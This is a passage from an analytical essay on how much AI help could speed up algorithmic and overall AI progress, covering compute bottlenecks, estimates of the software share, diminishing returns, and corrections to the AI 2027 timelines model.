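Separating taste from throughput reveals two problems with M_L. First, if AI gives staff better ideas as well as faster code, Greenblatt's test for M_L already counts the better ideas, so multiplying the resulting M_A by taste would count them twice. Second, the test may have no finite answer. Suppose AI with excellent taste makes algorithms improve 10 times faster, while human researchers without AI could reach at most 5.7 times on the same chips, however fast they worked. M_L would then be infinite, although M_A is only 10.

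Until recently, estimates of AI research taste were mostly guesses. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of it, the ability to design experiments and interpret their results once someone has chosen the problem. The model under test proposed experiments, and the same separate AI coder ran them each time, using up to 40 hours on a single H100 chip. Human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each of the eight tasks, and the best human attempt became the baseline. The top model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the baseline (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning that it reached a given score with less than half the chip time.

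An efficiency of 2.3 doesn't translate directly into an M_A of 2.3. It would if research were limited only by running experiments one after another, since each result would arrive in less than half the time. If the gain is worth the same as extra compute in Greenblatt's formula, it multiplies the pace of progress by 2.3^0.45, or about 1.45. The tasks also had quick feedback and clear scores, which much of the research at an AI company lacks.

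The trend may matter more than the level. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the efficiency of the best models had doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But when they measured only the quality of the final results, ignoring the compute used, they found a doubling time of 14.6 months throughout. The rapid trend is therefore evidence that models are reaching expert-level results sooner, not that their best results are improving at the same rate.

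### Does limited compute hold research back?

The large disagreements about M_A concern what happens when AI labor becomes abundant. One side argues that progress will always depend on experiments, so once every experiment is well designed, more researchers won't help much without more compute.

Epoch AI has made a more precise version of this argument using estimates from economics. The study behind the −0.4 in the table estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labor and capital in US manufacturing. If AI research were similar, even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers would speed up algorithmic progress only about 6 times at equal weights. Economists' estimates of ρ in other settings run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap the speedup at between about 2 and 100 times.

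Tom Davidson answers this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), partly by giving reasons to distrust the estimates of ρ borrowed from economics. Economists typically estimate ρ from situations where the ratio of labor to capital varies by a factor of about 2, while AI could raise research labor by several orders of magnitude. The estimates cover having more workers, but not smarter or faster ones. They also tend to be closer to zero over longer periods, perhaps because firms take years to reorganize production around a plentiful input. Davidson suggests that fast AI workers could reorganize research in days or weeks.

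These are good reasons to be less confident in a ceiling of 6, but most of them don't show where the ceiling is. To estimate it, Davidson relies mainly on judgment about what abundant labor could do, such as running smaller experiments, stopping them early and optimizing every part of the software. Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 fairly implausible, which at equal weights puts ρ between about −0.2 and 0. Davidson acknowledges that a skeptic could accept a low ceiling.

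Davidson also argues that research needs experiments rather than compute as such, and that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment takes. A company whose algorithms become twice as efficient can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. This argument applies to progress over time, not to M_A at a given moment, when the algorithms are fixed. Skeptics can also reply that progress depends on the number of experiments close in size to the biggest training runs, which doesn't grow when algorithms improve. Davidson answers that this number has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed as it should have if those experiments were essential.

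In the post with Lifland, Greenblatt estimates the effect of faster researchers by first considering slower ones. Greenblatt imagines three companies with the same total compute. NormalCorp resembles a future leading AI company, with 4,000 technical staff and a year to work. SlowCorp has 800 staff, none better than NormalCorp's median, and only a week. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 workers, all world-class, and 50 years. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its time to match what SlowCorp achieved. If losing that much labor makes research at least 10 times slower, gaining a similar amount should speed it up about as much. Greenblatt's best guess for AutomatedCorp is a 20-times speedup.

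The argument depends on slowdowns and speedups being symmetric, which they are under Cobb-Douglas but not under CES. Using Greenblatt's discounts for parallel labor and ignoring differences in skill, SlowCorp has about 1/150 of NormalCorp's labor, and AutomatedCorp has about 160 times NormalCorp's. Under Cobb-Douglas with an exponent of 0.5, SlowCorp is 12 to 13 times slower than NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp is 12 to 13 times faster. Under CES with ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, SlowCorp is about 37 times slower, but AutomatedCorp is only about 4 times faster. Someone who believes there is a low ceiling on the speedup from more labor can therefore agree that SlowCorp would do very badly and still expect only a small speedup at AutomatedCorp.

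Greenblatt replies that it would be a strange coincidence if the ceiling were just above our current pace. Aliens with our computers who thought 50 times more slowly could make the same argument about a ceiling just above their own pace, and they would be wrong, since we are already far above it. Compute for AI research has also grown by over seven orders of magnitude since 2012, far more than labor, so it would be surprising if the two were in balance today.

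One possible answer is that we can observe the balance between chips and researchers. AI companies compete for both chips and top researchers, which suggests that more of either would still help. The slow aliens would already have more chips than they could use, so they wouldn't seek more. I don't think this settles the question, because more chips might help even very slow researchers, who could run every test at full scale or let an automated search try thousands of designs. Still, it weakens the claim that outside evidence can't distinguish our situation from theirs.

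AI researchers also disagree. Forethought interviewed five of them about a hypothetical company with 30 copies of each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast, for 900 times the cognitive labor. Most saw compute as the main constraint, and one said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for it. They disagreed about how much choosing better experiments could make up for limited compute. One thought that people already choose experiments well and that noise in the results limits any improvement. Another thought that experiments vary so much in value that always running the best ones could make a large difference.

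They also doubted that small experiments could always replace large ones, because some techniques work only at scale. For example, training on human feedback improves larger language models but may do nothing for GPT-2. Work such as fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model, needs little compute and would benefit more from extra labor.

Their estimates of the overall pace of progress ranged from 2 to 20 times the current pace. These are estimates of M_P, not M_A, because compute kept growing as usual in the scenario. The 900 isn't an M_L, because only a factor of 30 comes from speed. Estimates from five people in the interviewers' own networks aren't enough to choose between the formulas. But a pace of 20 times would be impossible with the ceiling of 5.7 at ρ = −0.4, while 2 times would be well within it.

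*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure how easily compute and research labor substitute for each other, using data on staff, wages and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. If the two were complements, the share of spending that went to researchers should have risen, but it fell. On this reading, labor and compute are easy to substitute, with an elasticity of 2.58.

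Whitfill and Wu then redid the analysis using the number of near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. The cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages because the biggest models grew so quickly, but companies still spent more on experiments. This time the estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At equal weights, an M_L of 10 gives an M_A of 4.6 if the elasticity is 2.58, and no speedup if it is zero.

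The data can't show which version is right. They contain only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff numbers include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, but the second analysis relies on differences in that number. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They also cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption of a third.

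AI companies could get better evidence by running experiments on their own teams. Ho and Whitfill propose giving teams randomized compute budgets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying labor as well, perhaps using AI workers to keep the cost down. Their cheapest proposal is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

A survey about doublings would have the same problem that the table shows at small speedups. Under Cobb-Douglas, the gain from doubling both inputs equals the gain from doubling labor times the gain from doubling compute. At ρ = −0.4 with equal weights, that product is only about 5% less than the gain from doubling both, and managers' guesses won't be accurate enough to detect the difference. With tenfold changes the gap is about 40%, so a trial giving a few teams ten times their usual compute, or a tenth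 of it, would be much more informative.

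## How much does faster algorithmic progress speed up AI overall?

Effective compute grows because algorithms improve and training runs get bigger. AI help speeds up the first much more than the second, so the overall speedup, M_P, is smaller than the algorithmic speedup, M_A. The size of the gap depends mainly on the software share, s, the fraction of recent growth that came from algorithms.

### Adding the two sources of growth

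On a log scale, the two sources add:

log(effective compute) = log(training compute) + log(algorithmic efficiency)

Suppose that each year, without AI help, the first term on the right grows by c and the second by a. Total progress is then a + c a year, and s = a / (a + c). If AI makes algorithms improve M_A times faster and training compute grows as before, yearly progress becomes M_A × a + c. Dividing by the old pace gives

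M_P = s × M_A + (1 − s)

For example, suppose training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 4-fold a year. Effective compute then grows 16-fold a year, and s is 1/2. An M_A of 2 raises the yearly algorithmic gain from 4-fold to 4 × 4 = 16-fold, so effective compute grows 4 × 16 = 64-fold. Since 64 is 16^1.5, each year now brings 1.5 years of progress at the old rate, and M_P is 1.5.

If training compute stops growing, the second term disappears:

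M_P = s × M_A

This version compares progress with the recent past, when training compute was growing. A company without AI whose training runs had also stopped growing would progress more slowly than in the recent past, and the company with AI would progress M_A times as fast as that company.

| M_A | s = 1/2, compute growing | s = 1/2, compute frozen | s = 2/3, compute growing | s = 2/3, compute frozen |
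|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 5 | 7 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 50 | 67 | 66.7 |

Growth in training compute matters a lot when the speedup in algorithmic progress is small. If s is 1/2 and training compute stops growing, an M_A of 2 only makes up for the lost compute growth, and AI capabilities improve no faster than before. When the speedup is large, compute growth hardly matters, because algorithms supply nearly all the progress with or without it.

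With Greenblatt's best-guess exponent, making researchers 4 times faster makes algorithms improve about 2.1 times faster. By the formula, overall progress is then just under 1.6 times faster if s = 1/2.

In this formula, M_P can rise without limit as M_A does, because algorithmic progress and training compute contribute in parallel. Training compute therefore isn't a bottleneck, unlike waiting for experiments in the research process, where Amdahl's law applies because steps have to happen one after another. The evidence is mixed on whether real algorithmic progress can get that far ahead of training compute.

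### Converting a survey answer back

AI 2027 used this relationship in reverse, to get an algorithmic multiplier from an overall one. The survey of AI company employees had asked about the overall pace of progress, and the direct answers averaged about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled that average to 10, reasoning that about half of current progress comes from training compute.

Doubling is the right conversion for frozen compute. But the survey told respondents to imagine compute growing at its usual rate, and for that case

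M_A = (M_P − (1 − s)) / s

With M_P at 5 and s at 1/2, this gives 9. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that their shortcut holds for high multipliers, and the error here is small. They then multiplied by another 2.5, because their superhuman AI researchers would all be as good as the company's best, and got 24. Starting from 9 would have given about 22.

At s = 1/2, doubling overstates M_A by exactly 1, so the error is proportionally larger for small speedups. The lowest answer in the survey was about 1.5, which doubling turns into 3 instead of the correct 2. Doubling would turn an answer of 1, which means no acceleration, into an M_A of 2.

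The choice of s matters more than the shortcut. An M_P of 5 implies an M_A of 7 if s is 2/3, and about 12 if s is 0.36, a value from one of the estimates below.

### Years of progress compressed into one

Some forecasts give the number of years of progress that would fit into one year instead of a multiplier. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, simulates what happens after AI fully automates AI research. The simulation has enough AI to replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast. Compute stays constant, and all the progress comes from software.

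Davidson and Houlden nevertheless measure that progress in years of past overall progress, which came from both software and compute. They assume software contributed half of it (s = 1/2), so "three years of progress in one year" means six years of software progress in one year, or an average M_A of 6. "Ten years in one" requires an average of 20, so reading it as an algorithmic speedup of 10 would understate the speedup by a factor of two.

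Effective compute has recently grown about 10-fold a year by one estimate, or 1,000-fold over three years. Software accounts for half of that growth on a log scale, about 3.2-fold a year, so software progress alone would take about six years to produce the same 1,000-fold increase.

Their starting value for M_A has a median of 8 and a range from 2 to 32, which puts the initial M_P at 4, with a range from 1 to 16. Progress then speeds up or slows down depending on how hard further improvements are to find. Davidson and Houlden get these probabilities:

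| Past overall progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

They advise taking at most one significant figure seriously, so their main results are about a 60% chance of three years of AI progress in one year and about a 20% chance of ten. They also modeled AI's help with research increasing gradually before full automation. This barely changed the chance of three years in one but raised the chance of ten to 32%, presumably because that version starts with better returns to research and more room for improvement.

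If training compute kept growing at its old rate, it would add half a year of progress per calendar year, raising the yearly total from three years of progress to three and a half. The same six years of simulated software progress would be worth 3.6 years of overall progress if the software share, s, were 0.6, but only 2.2 years if it were 0.36.

### A forecast of threefold acceleration

In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, published in August 2025, METR asked forecasters directly about overall progress. It defined a threefold acceleration as six years' growth in effective compute, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, within two years.

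If training compute grows as before, the formula implies that an M_P of 3 requires an M_A of 5 at s = 1/2, or 4 at s = 2/3. An M_A of 5 is also AI 2027's multiplier for the superhuman coder. A spending boom that made training runs grow much faster would also meet the definition, even without any help from AI. But the forecasters thought a large acceleration in physical compute was unlikely, and expected the fastest acceleration in post-training, the work that improves a model after its main training run.

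METR also asked how the median probabilities, 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters, would change if AI did better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects. The experts' median rose only to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%, which removed most of the disagreement. Superhuman scores on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, would have given both groups little new information, since many already expected AI to reach them by 2027. If a panel of experts had agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the surveyed experts would have thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more skeptical.

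The two groups also disagreed about the consequences. METR asked about extreme events such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when told to assume a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, but this did not close the gap.

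These results come from 18 people, whose answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude. The experts also weren't a representative sample of AI researchers. One had a doctorate in computer science, one had a master's degree in a relevant area, and three others had done machine learning research.

Some participants may also have answered a different question. In their written explanations, the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence, which isn't part of the definition, while the superforecasters were split on this. Participants could also easily have taken "three times faster" as a claim about research. Someone who pictured algorithms improving 3 times faster would have been imagining an M_P of only 2 at s = 1/2, a much easier condition to meet.

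METR could have added to the confusion by describing the acceleration, in shorthand, as fitting the past three years of improvements, from before ChatGPT to GPT-5, into each year. The formal definition uses 2018 to 2024, and the two match only if progress was equally fast in both periods.

### How large is the software share?

Estimates of s differ widely, and half is a convenient value. Growth in training compute is easier to measure than algorithmic progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, cite an estimate that the compute used to train frontier models has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 per year. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 per year, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI.

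The top of that range comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization. For each level of capability, it finds the models released from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The slope of a line through these models gives the rate at which the compute requirement fell. The median slope was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Taking other research into account, MIRI expected about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

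Whitfill and colleagues started from METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. They subtracted the growth that bigger training runs could explain and attributed the rest to algorithms. They estimated algorithmic progress at 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37.

Taking 4.5-fold annual growth in training compute, each rate of algorithmic progress implies a value of s:

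| Algorithmic progress per year | Source of the figure | s | M_P if M_A = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Bottom of Epoch AI's 80% interval | 0.32 | 3.8 |
| 3.5-fold | Whitfill and colleagues | 0.45 | 5.1 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 0.60 | 6.4 |
| 20-fold | MIRI's overall expectation | 0.67 | 7.0 |
| 60-fold | MIRI's weighted average | 0.73 | 7.6 |

The rates differ by a factor of 30, but M_P only doubles from the top of the table to the bottom, because s depends on logarithms. Disagreement about the rate matters much more for predicting how capable AI will become than for converting M_A into M_P.

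An older estimate of s is near the low end. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) reports that earlier research attributed just over four orders of magnitude of growth in ten years to algorithms and seven to training compute, which makes s about 4/11, or 0.36.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 blog post by a self-described non-expert, argues that the core learning algorithms have improved much more slowly. It estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the right settings for it, they have become less than 10 times as efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year. This excludes gains from better data and engineering. In the post's main example, the cost of matching GPT-2 fell about 600-fold in seven years. The post suggests that this came from 6-fold cheaper hardware and gains of 5-fold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from engineering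 optimizations and 8-fold from better data. The last three count as algorithmic progress in the broad sense and multiply to 100-fold, or a little under 2-fold a year. That is slightly below the lowest rate in the table, although GPT-2 is tiny by today's standards and may be a poor guide to frontier models.

The same post describes a way to count gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and slow communication between them cuts the share of their capacity the company can use from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then get the share back to 60%. If the estimate of compute growth assumes that the new chips run as efficiently as the old ones, it already includes this improvement. Counting the improvement again as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain inflates both s and the total.

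The Epoch Capabilities Index allows a rough check on how fast effective compute is growing. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate from Epoch AI's data implies that a 10-fold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points to the index. The AI Futures Project estimated in summer 2026 that the leading score was rising by 15 points a year. Together these imply that effective compute grows about 10-fold a year, as Davidson and Houlden assume. If training compute accounted for 4.5-fold of that, algorithms would account for only about 2.2-fold, well below Epoch AI's best guess of 10-fold.

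One possible explanation is that training compute has been growing more slowly than 4.5-fold. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute, and in such a period s would be close to 1. Another possible explanation is that the highest estimates measure catch-up, which is how much cheaper it becomes to match what a leading model has already done. MIRI distinguishes this from progress at the frontier, and the two can proceed at different rates.

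Catch-up is easier partly because developers can distill a large model into a smaller one. One early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities and took about 3% as much compute to train. In an estimate of algorithmic progress, this looks like a more than 30-fold gain, since researchers typically don't count the larger model's compute. But distillation by itself doesn't produce a model better than the larger one. For M_P, which is about how fast the frontier moves, an s based on catch-up rates is probably too high.

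### Improvements that only work at scale

The formula assumes that an algorithmic improvement reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale of training. If a new method halves the compute a small model needs, it would also halve the compute a large one needs. Transformers don't fit this assumption, since their advantage over LSTMs grows with scale.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) divides algorithmic improvements into those that help at any scale and those that help only with a lot of compute. For example, multi-query attention, which saves memory, offered little benefit to the small models on which researchers first tested it in 2019, but became important once models were big enough to run short of memory. Josephson's team added three improvements that help at any scale to a scaled-down GPT-2 and found a combined gain of about 3.5-fold. Improvements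 that depend on scale can give gains of 10- to 50-fold or more, and Josephson estimates that they account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. However, the team didn't test each method at several scales and relied partly on published work to classify them.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the work of Gundlach and colleagues to show how much this could matter. With the actual growth in training compute, algorithms became about 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025, with efficiency doubling about every 7 months. If a developer had kept its training runs at 10^18 operations, the gain would have been only 155-fold, with efficiency doubling about every 13 months.

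On a log scale, 155-fold is about half of 21,400-fold. The other half came from using the same algorithms in bigger training runs. If the measured s is 1/2, and faster research speeds up only the part of algorithmic progress that doesn't depend on growing scale, the share that AI can accelerate is 1/4. An M_A of 10 would then give an M_P of about 3.3 with growing compute and 2.5 with frozen compute, compared with 5.5 and 5 in the first table.

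This correction is very uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments at up to 10^18 operations and extrapolated to 10^23. They didn't experiment with better data or post-training, which may account for many of the recent gains. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for most of the 155-fold gain, so the result depends heavily on a single discovery.

It isn't clear that scale dependence should lower forecasts for a period of frozen compute. Forethought points out that today's much larger training runs may have opened up a set of undiscovered algorithms. An AI workforce starting with training runs of 10^27 operations could then make discoveries that weren't available at 10^18, and past progress at small scales would be a poor guide to how quickly it would make them.

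### When slower compute growth also slows research

The simple formula probably understates how much a slowdown in compute would slow overall progress. If s is 1/2 and training compute grows at half its usual rate on a log scale, the formula predicts that overall progress without AI help would be a quarter slower. But companies usually increase experiment compute and training compute together, so experiment compute would probably grow more slowly too, and algorithmic progress needs experiments.

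Whitfill and colleagues consider the extreme case in which experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. Because improvements get harder to find, steady progress requires steadily growing experiment compute. After a period of adjustment, halving the growth of all research compute therefore halves algorithmic progress too, so overall progress falls by half rather than a quarter. When they add human researchers as a second input, with staff growing at OpenAI's past rate, overall progress still falls by about 45%.

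Part of this model was tested by comparing language models from two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which uses the same algorithms at several sizes. In both, a given percentage increase in training compute raised the time horizon by roughly the same percentage. This fits the idea that better algorithms act like extra compute, since the relationship was similar in two families with different algorithms. But both are families of Transformers from about the same time, so the comparison couldn't have revealed a difference like the one between Transformers and LSTMs. The gains also leveled off slightly for the largest models.

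Whitfill and colleagues estimated that AI would reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029 if compute growth slows from about 2028, as OpenAI projects. Those dates assumed the long-run trend of time horizons doubling every seven months, but progress has since been faster. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time since 2024 at about three months.

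The bigger limitation is that the model leaves out AI labor. The extreme version assumes that extra researchers of any kind add nothing, which rules out a software-driven explosion by assumption. In the version with human researchers, fast enough growth in AI labor could make up for slower growth in compute. The model therefore can't be used to determine how large M_A will be, but it shows that M_A may multiply a smaller number than it used to.

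For example, suppose with compute frozen and no AI help, algorithms would improve at half their recent pace. An M_A of 10 then makes them improve at 5 times the recent pace, and at s = 1/2 overall progress runs at 2.5 times its recent pace, not 5. M_A is still 10, because it compares progress with and without AI on the same computers. Even with a constant M_A, the pace can keep falling as the remaining improvements get harder to find.

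### Is effective compute the same as capability?

M_P is supposed to measure growth in capability, but the formula measures growth in effective compute. One difficulty is that better algorithms can let a company do the same task with less compute, or let it do something no earlier model could. Chan and colleagues write that a measure of software quality should cover both, and that it is "currently unclear" how to weigh one against the other.

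*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models tested on different benchmarks on a common scale. It separately estimates how much the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls over time, and how much capability rises over time for a fixed amount of training compute. If algorithmic improvements were equivalent to multiplying training compute by the same factor at every level of compute, either estimate could be calculated from the other. The data included too few models across a wide range of training compute to test that assumption.

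Prices are a particularly poor measure of M_P. The price of running a model at a fixed level of capability has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains that the decline also reflects cheaper hardware, companies' pricing decisions, and extra spending on training to make models cheaper to run. Once hardware is accounted for, the algorithmic part of the decline is close to the rate at which training becomes more efficient.

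Models that take less compute to run still help research, because a company can run more of them. Davidson and Houlden therefore measure software progress in copies of an AI system, and count any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies as one doubling. They think doubling training efficiency helps more than doubling the number of copies, because it also makes each copy smarter, so they count it as about two doublings of software. In their model, training efficiency doubles every six months and software every three. Both figures describe the same progress, and a speedup of 8 is the same in either unit as long as the conversion rate stays constant. But comparing one forecaster's software doublings with another's training efficiency doublings would show a twofold acceleration that isn't real.

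Capability scores raise a similar problem. Suppose a model's score on some index rises by one point every month, and doubling the time horizon takes seven more points for weak models but only three for strong ones. As models improve, the doubling time will fall from seven months to three, so progress measured by time horizon will become more than twice as fast while the index keeps rising at the same pace.

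The fall in the measured doubling time since 2024 could reflect a real acceleration, this kind of change in the relationship between measures, or both. It is hard to tell which from effective compute, because estimating it for models with different algorithms requires judging when two models are equally capable, usually from benchmark scores.

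## Does a constant multiplier keep progress faster for good?

Under the model that economists usually apply to research, a company with an algorithmic speedup (M_A) of 2 for five years will make about six years' worth of algorithmic progress, rather than ten. Faster progress uses up the easier improvements sooner, so the gain fades unless the multiplier keeps rising.

### How improvements get harder to find

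The model comes from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones, and Cunningham and colleagues start from it in their analysis of AI. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* writes it as

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R

Here S is algorithmic efficiency (unrelated to the software share, s), R is research effort, which combines labor and compute, and β measures how fast improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides by S gives

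growth rate of S = R / S^β

If β is 1, a company whose algorithms have become twice as efficient needs twice the research effort to keep improving them by the same percentage each year. If β is 0.5, it needs about 1.4 times the effort. If β is 0, it needs no more effort than before. METR's model uses values from 0.3 to 1.

When research effort grows at a constant rate g, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows at the rate g/β. For example, if research effort doubles every year, efficiency doubles every year at a β of 1 and grows about tenfold a year at a β of 0.3. A steady trend in algorithmic progress can therefore depend on rapid growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research effort in AI has roughly tripled each year. Chan and colleagues describe a similar pattern in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where maintaining the same rate of progress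 has taken much more research labor over time.

### Five years at a multiplier of 2

Adding up the Jones equation over time shows that S^β is proportional to cumulative research effort, which is all the research the company has done so far. If research effort has doubled every year for a long time, cumulative effort has too, so one year of ordinary progress corresponds to one doubling of cumulative effort.

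If cumulative effort starts at 1 unit, then without AI the company would add 1 unit in the first year, 2 in the second and 4 in the third. With a constant multiplier of 2, it would add 2, 4 and 8.

| Year | Cumulative effort without AI | Cumulative effort with AI | Years of ordinary progress made that year | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 1.22 | 2.81 |
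| 3 | 8 | 15 | 1.10 | 3.91 |
| 4 | 16 | 31 | 1.05 | 4.95 |
| 5 | 32 | 63 | 1.02 | 5.98 |

Progress runs at twice its old pace when the multiplier is first applied, but averages 1.58 times the old pace over the first year. By the fifth year, the pace is almost back to normal and the company is about one year ahead of where it would have been.

For any multiplier m and growth rate g, starting from steady growth,

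years of ordinary progress after t years = ln(1 + m × (e^(gt) − 1)) / g

As t grows, this approaches t + ln(m)/g, so the company ends up ln(m)/g years ahead. This lead doesn't depend on β, which only determines how much efficiency improves in an ordinary year. In the long run, the lead depends on the multiplier's final value, not on whether it arrives suddenly or gradually.

If research effort doubles every year, a constant multiplier of 5 puts the company 2.3 years ahead. To make ten years of progress in five, it would need a constant multiplier of 33. If research effort triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, a multiplier of 2 puts the company less than eight months ahead in total. If research effort grows by only 10% a year, the same multiplier eventually puts the company about seven years ahead, because it would need that long to double its research effort without AI.

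M_A stays at 2 throughout. If the company lost its AI at the end of year five, its algorithms would improve at about half their old pace, because it would have its normal research effort but face harder problems than it would have reached by then without AI.

Simple multiplication works if research effort without AI is constant. A multiplier of 2 then lets the company do two years of human-only research every year, indefinitely. AI 2027's takeoff forecast held staff and compute fixed, so it could divide the time humans alone would need by the multiplier. Simple multiplication was a problem in a companion forecast, which measured progress against a trend that growing staff and compute had sustained.

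### How AI 2027 forecast the superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when AI 2027's first milestone, the superhuman coder, would arrive. It first estimated how many months of AI progress this would take at the 2024 rate. One version extrapolated METR's time horizons. The other started from the date when AI would reach a very high score on the RE-Bench research tasks and added the estimated time to close the remaining gaps, such as learning to work without outside feedback. A simulation then converted these months into calendar time, allowing for AI that speeds up research along the way.

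The blogger titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, wrote out the equations in the simulation's code in June 2025. In words, they are

algorithmic rate = present multiplier × (final multiplier / present multiplier)^(fraction of the way there)

overall rate = (algorithmic rate + 1) / 2

The final multiplier is for the superhuman coder. The second equation converts M_A to M_P, with a software share of one half and training compute growing as usual. It correctly applies the multiplier only to algorithms. Each simulated day, the program added one day's progress times the overall rate, until the total reached the required number of months.

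In titotal's comparison of Lifland's results for the RE-Bench version, the median date for the superhuman coder was four years later without these speedups. The speedups also made the time-horizon trend that Lifland and Jurkovic called "exponential" grow faster than exponentially in the simulation.

The first equation contained a bug. Lifland and Jurkovic meant to interpolate only the part of the multiplier above 1, since a multiplier of 1 means no help from AI, but the code interpolated the whole multiplier. In their example, the multiplier rises from 1.1 at present to 8.5 at the end, so the part above 1 rises from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway there, the part above 1 should be 0.1 × 75^0.5, or 0.87, which makes the multiplier 1.87. The code gave 1.1 × (8.5/1.1)^0.5, or 3.06. As a result, overall progress at that point was about twice its 2024 rate instead of 1.4 times. They estimate that the bug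 changed the model's median date by about nine months.

titotal had noticed a symptom of the bug before reporting it. Running the equations backward from 2025 implied that overall progress was by then about 66% faster than in 2022. By Jurkovic's own estimate, AI tools from 2022 to 2024 had made algorithmic progress only 3 to 30% faster. titotal blamed the choice of equation, saying it had "sparse justification". The missing subtraction explains the mismatch, because the faulty formula falls toward zero in the past, while the intended one falls toward 1. Correcting the formula removes this objection but doesn't show that the intended curve is right.

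### The December 2025 correction

Fixing the interpolation would not have solved a deeper problem. The model counted a month with a multiplier of 2 as two months of algorithmic progress at the 2024 rate, however much progress had come before. The AI Futures Project acknowledged in December 2025 that this amounted to assuming a permanent twofold uplift would permanently double the growth rate of software efficiency. The modelers wrote that they hadn't realized they were making this assumption.

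If the multiplier stayed at 2 for five years, the old method would give 10 years of algorithmic progress and 7.5 years of overall AI progress. With research effort doubling every year, the Jones equation gives about 6 years of algorithmic progress and 5.5 years overall. The multiplier in the actual simulation rose over time, so some of the acceleration would have lasted, but the simulation still treated late improvements as no harder to make than those of 2024.

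The new model also differs from the old one in other ways. Using Lifland's median parameters, the old time-horizon model put the superhuman coder in January 2027, assuming that time horizons grow faster than exponentially. The new model put it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project divides the five-year difference roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller effect of AI help before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
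| New parameter estimates, mostly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in the leading company's compute and staff | 1 year |
| Treating experiment compute as an input to algorithmic progress | 1 year |

The two years in the first row combine the effects of diminishing returns and lower estimates of how much early AI systems help, and the post doesn't separate them. The bug accounted for half of the change in the multipliers between the present and the superhuman coder. The other half came from an interpolation method that was more optimistic than the new model even without the bug.

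About three of the five years therefore came from changing how the model turns AI help and experiment compute into progress. The project says these modeling improvements changed its views more than new evidence about AI did. This is a reason to be cautious about the new date too, since another overlooked assumption could move it just as much.

### What it takes to stay ahead

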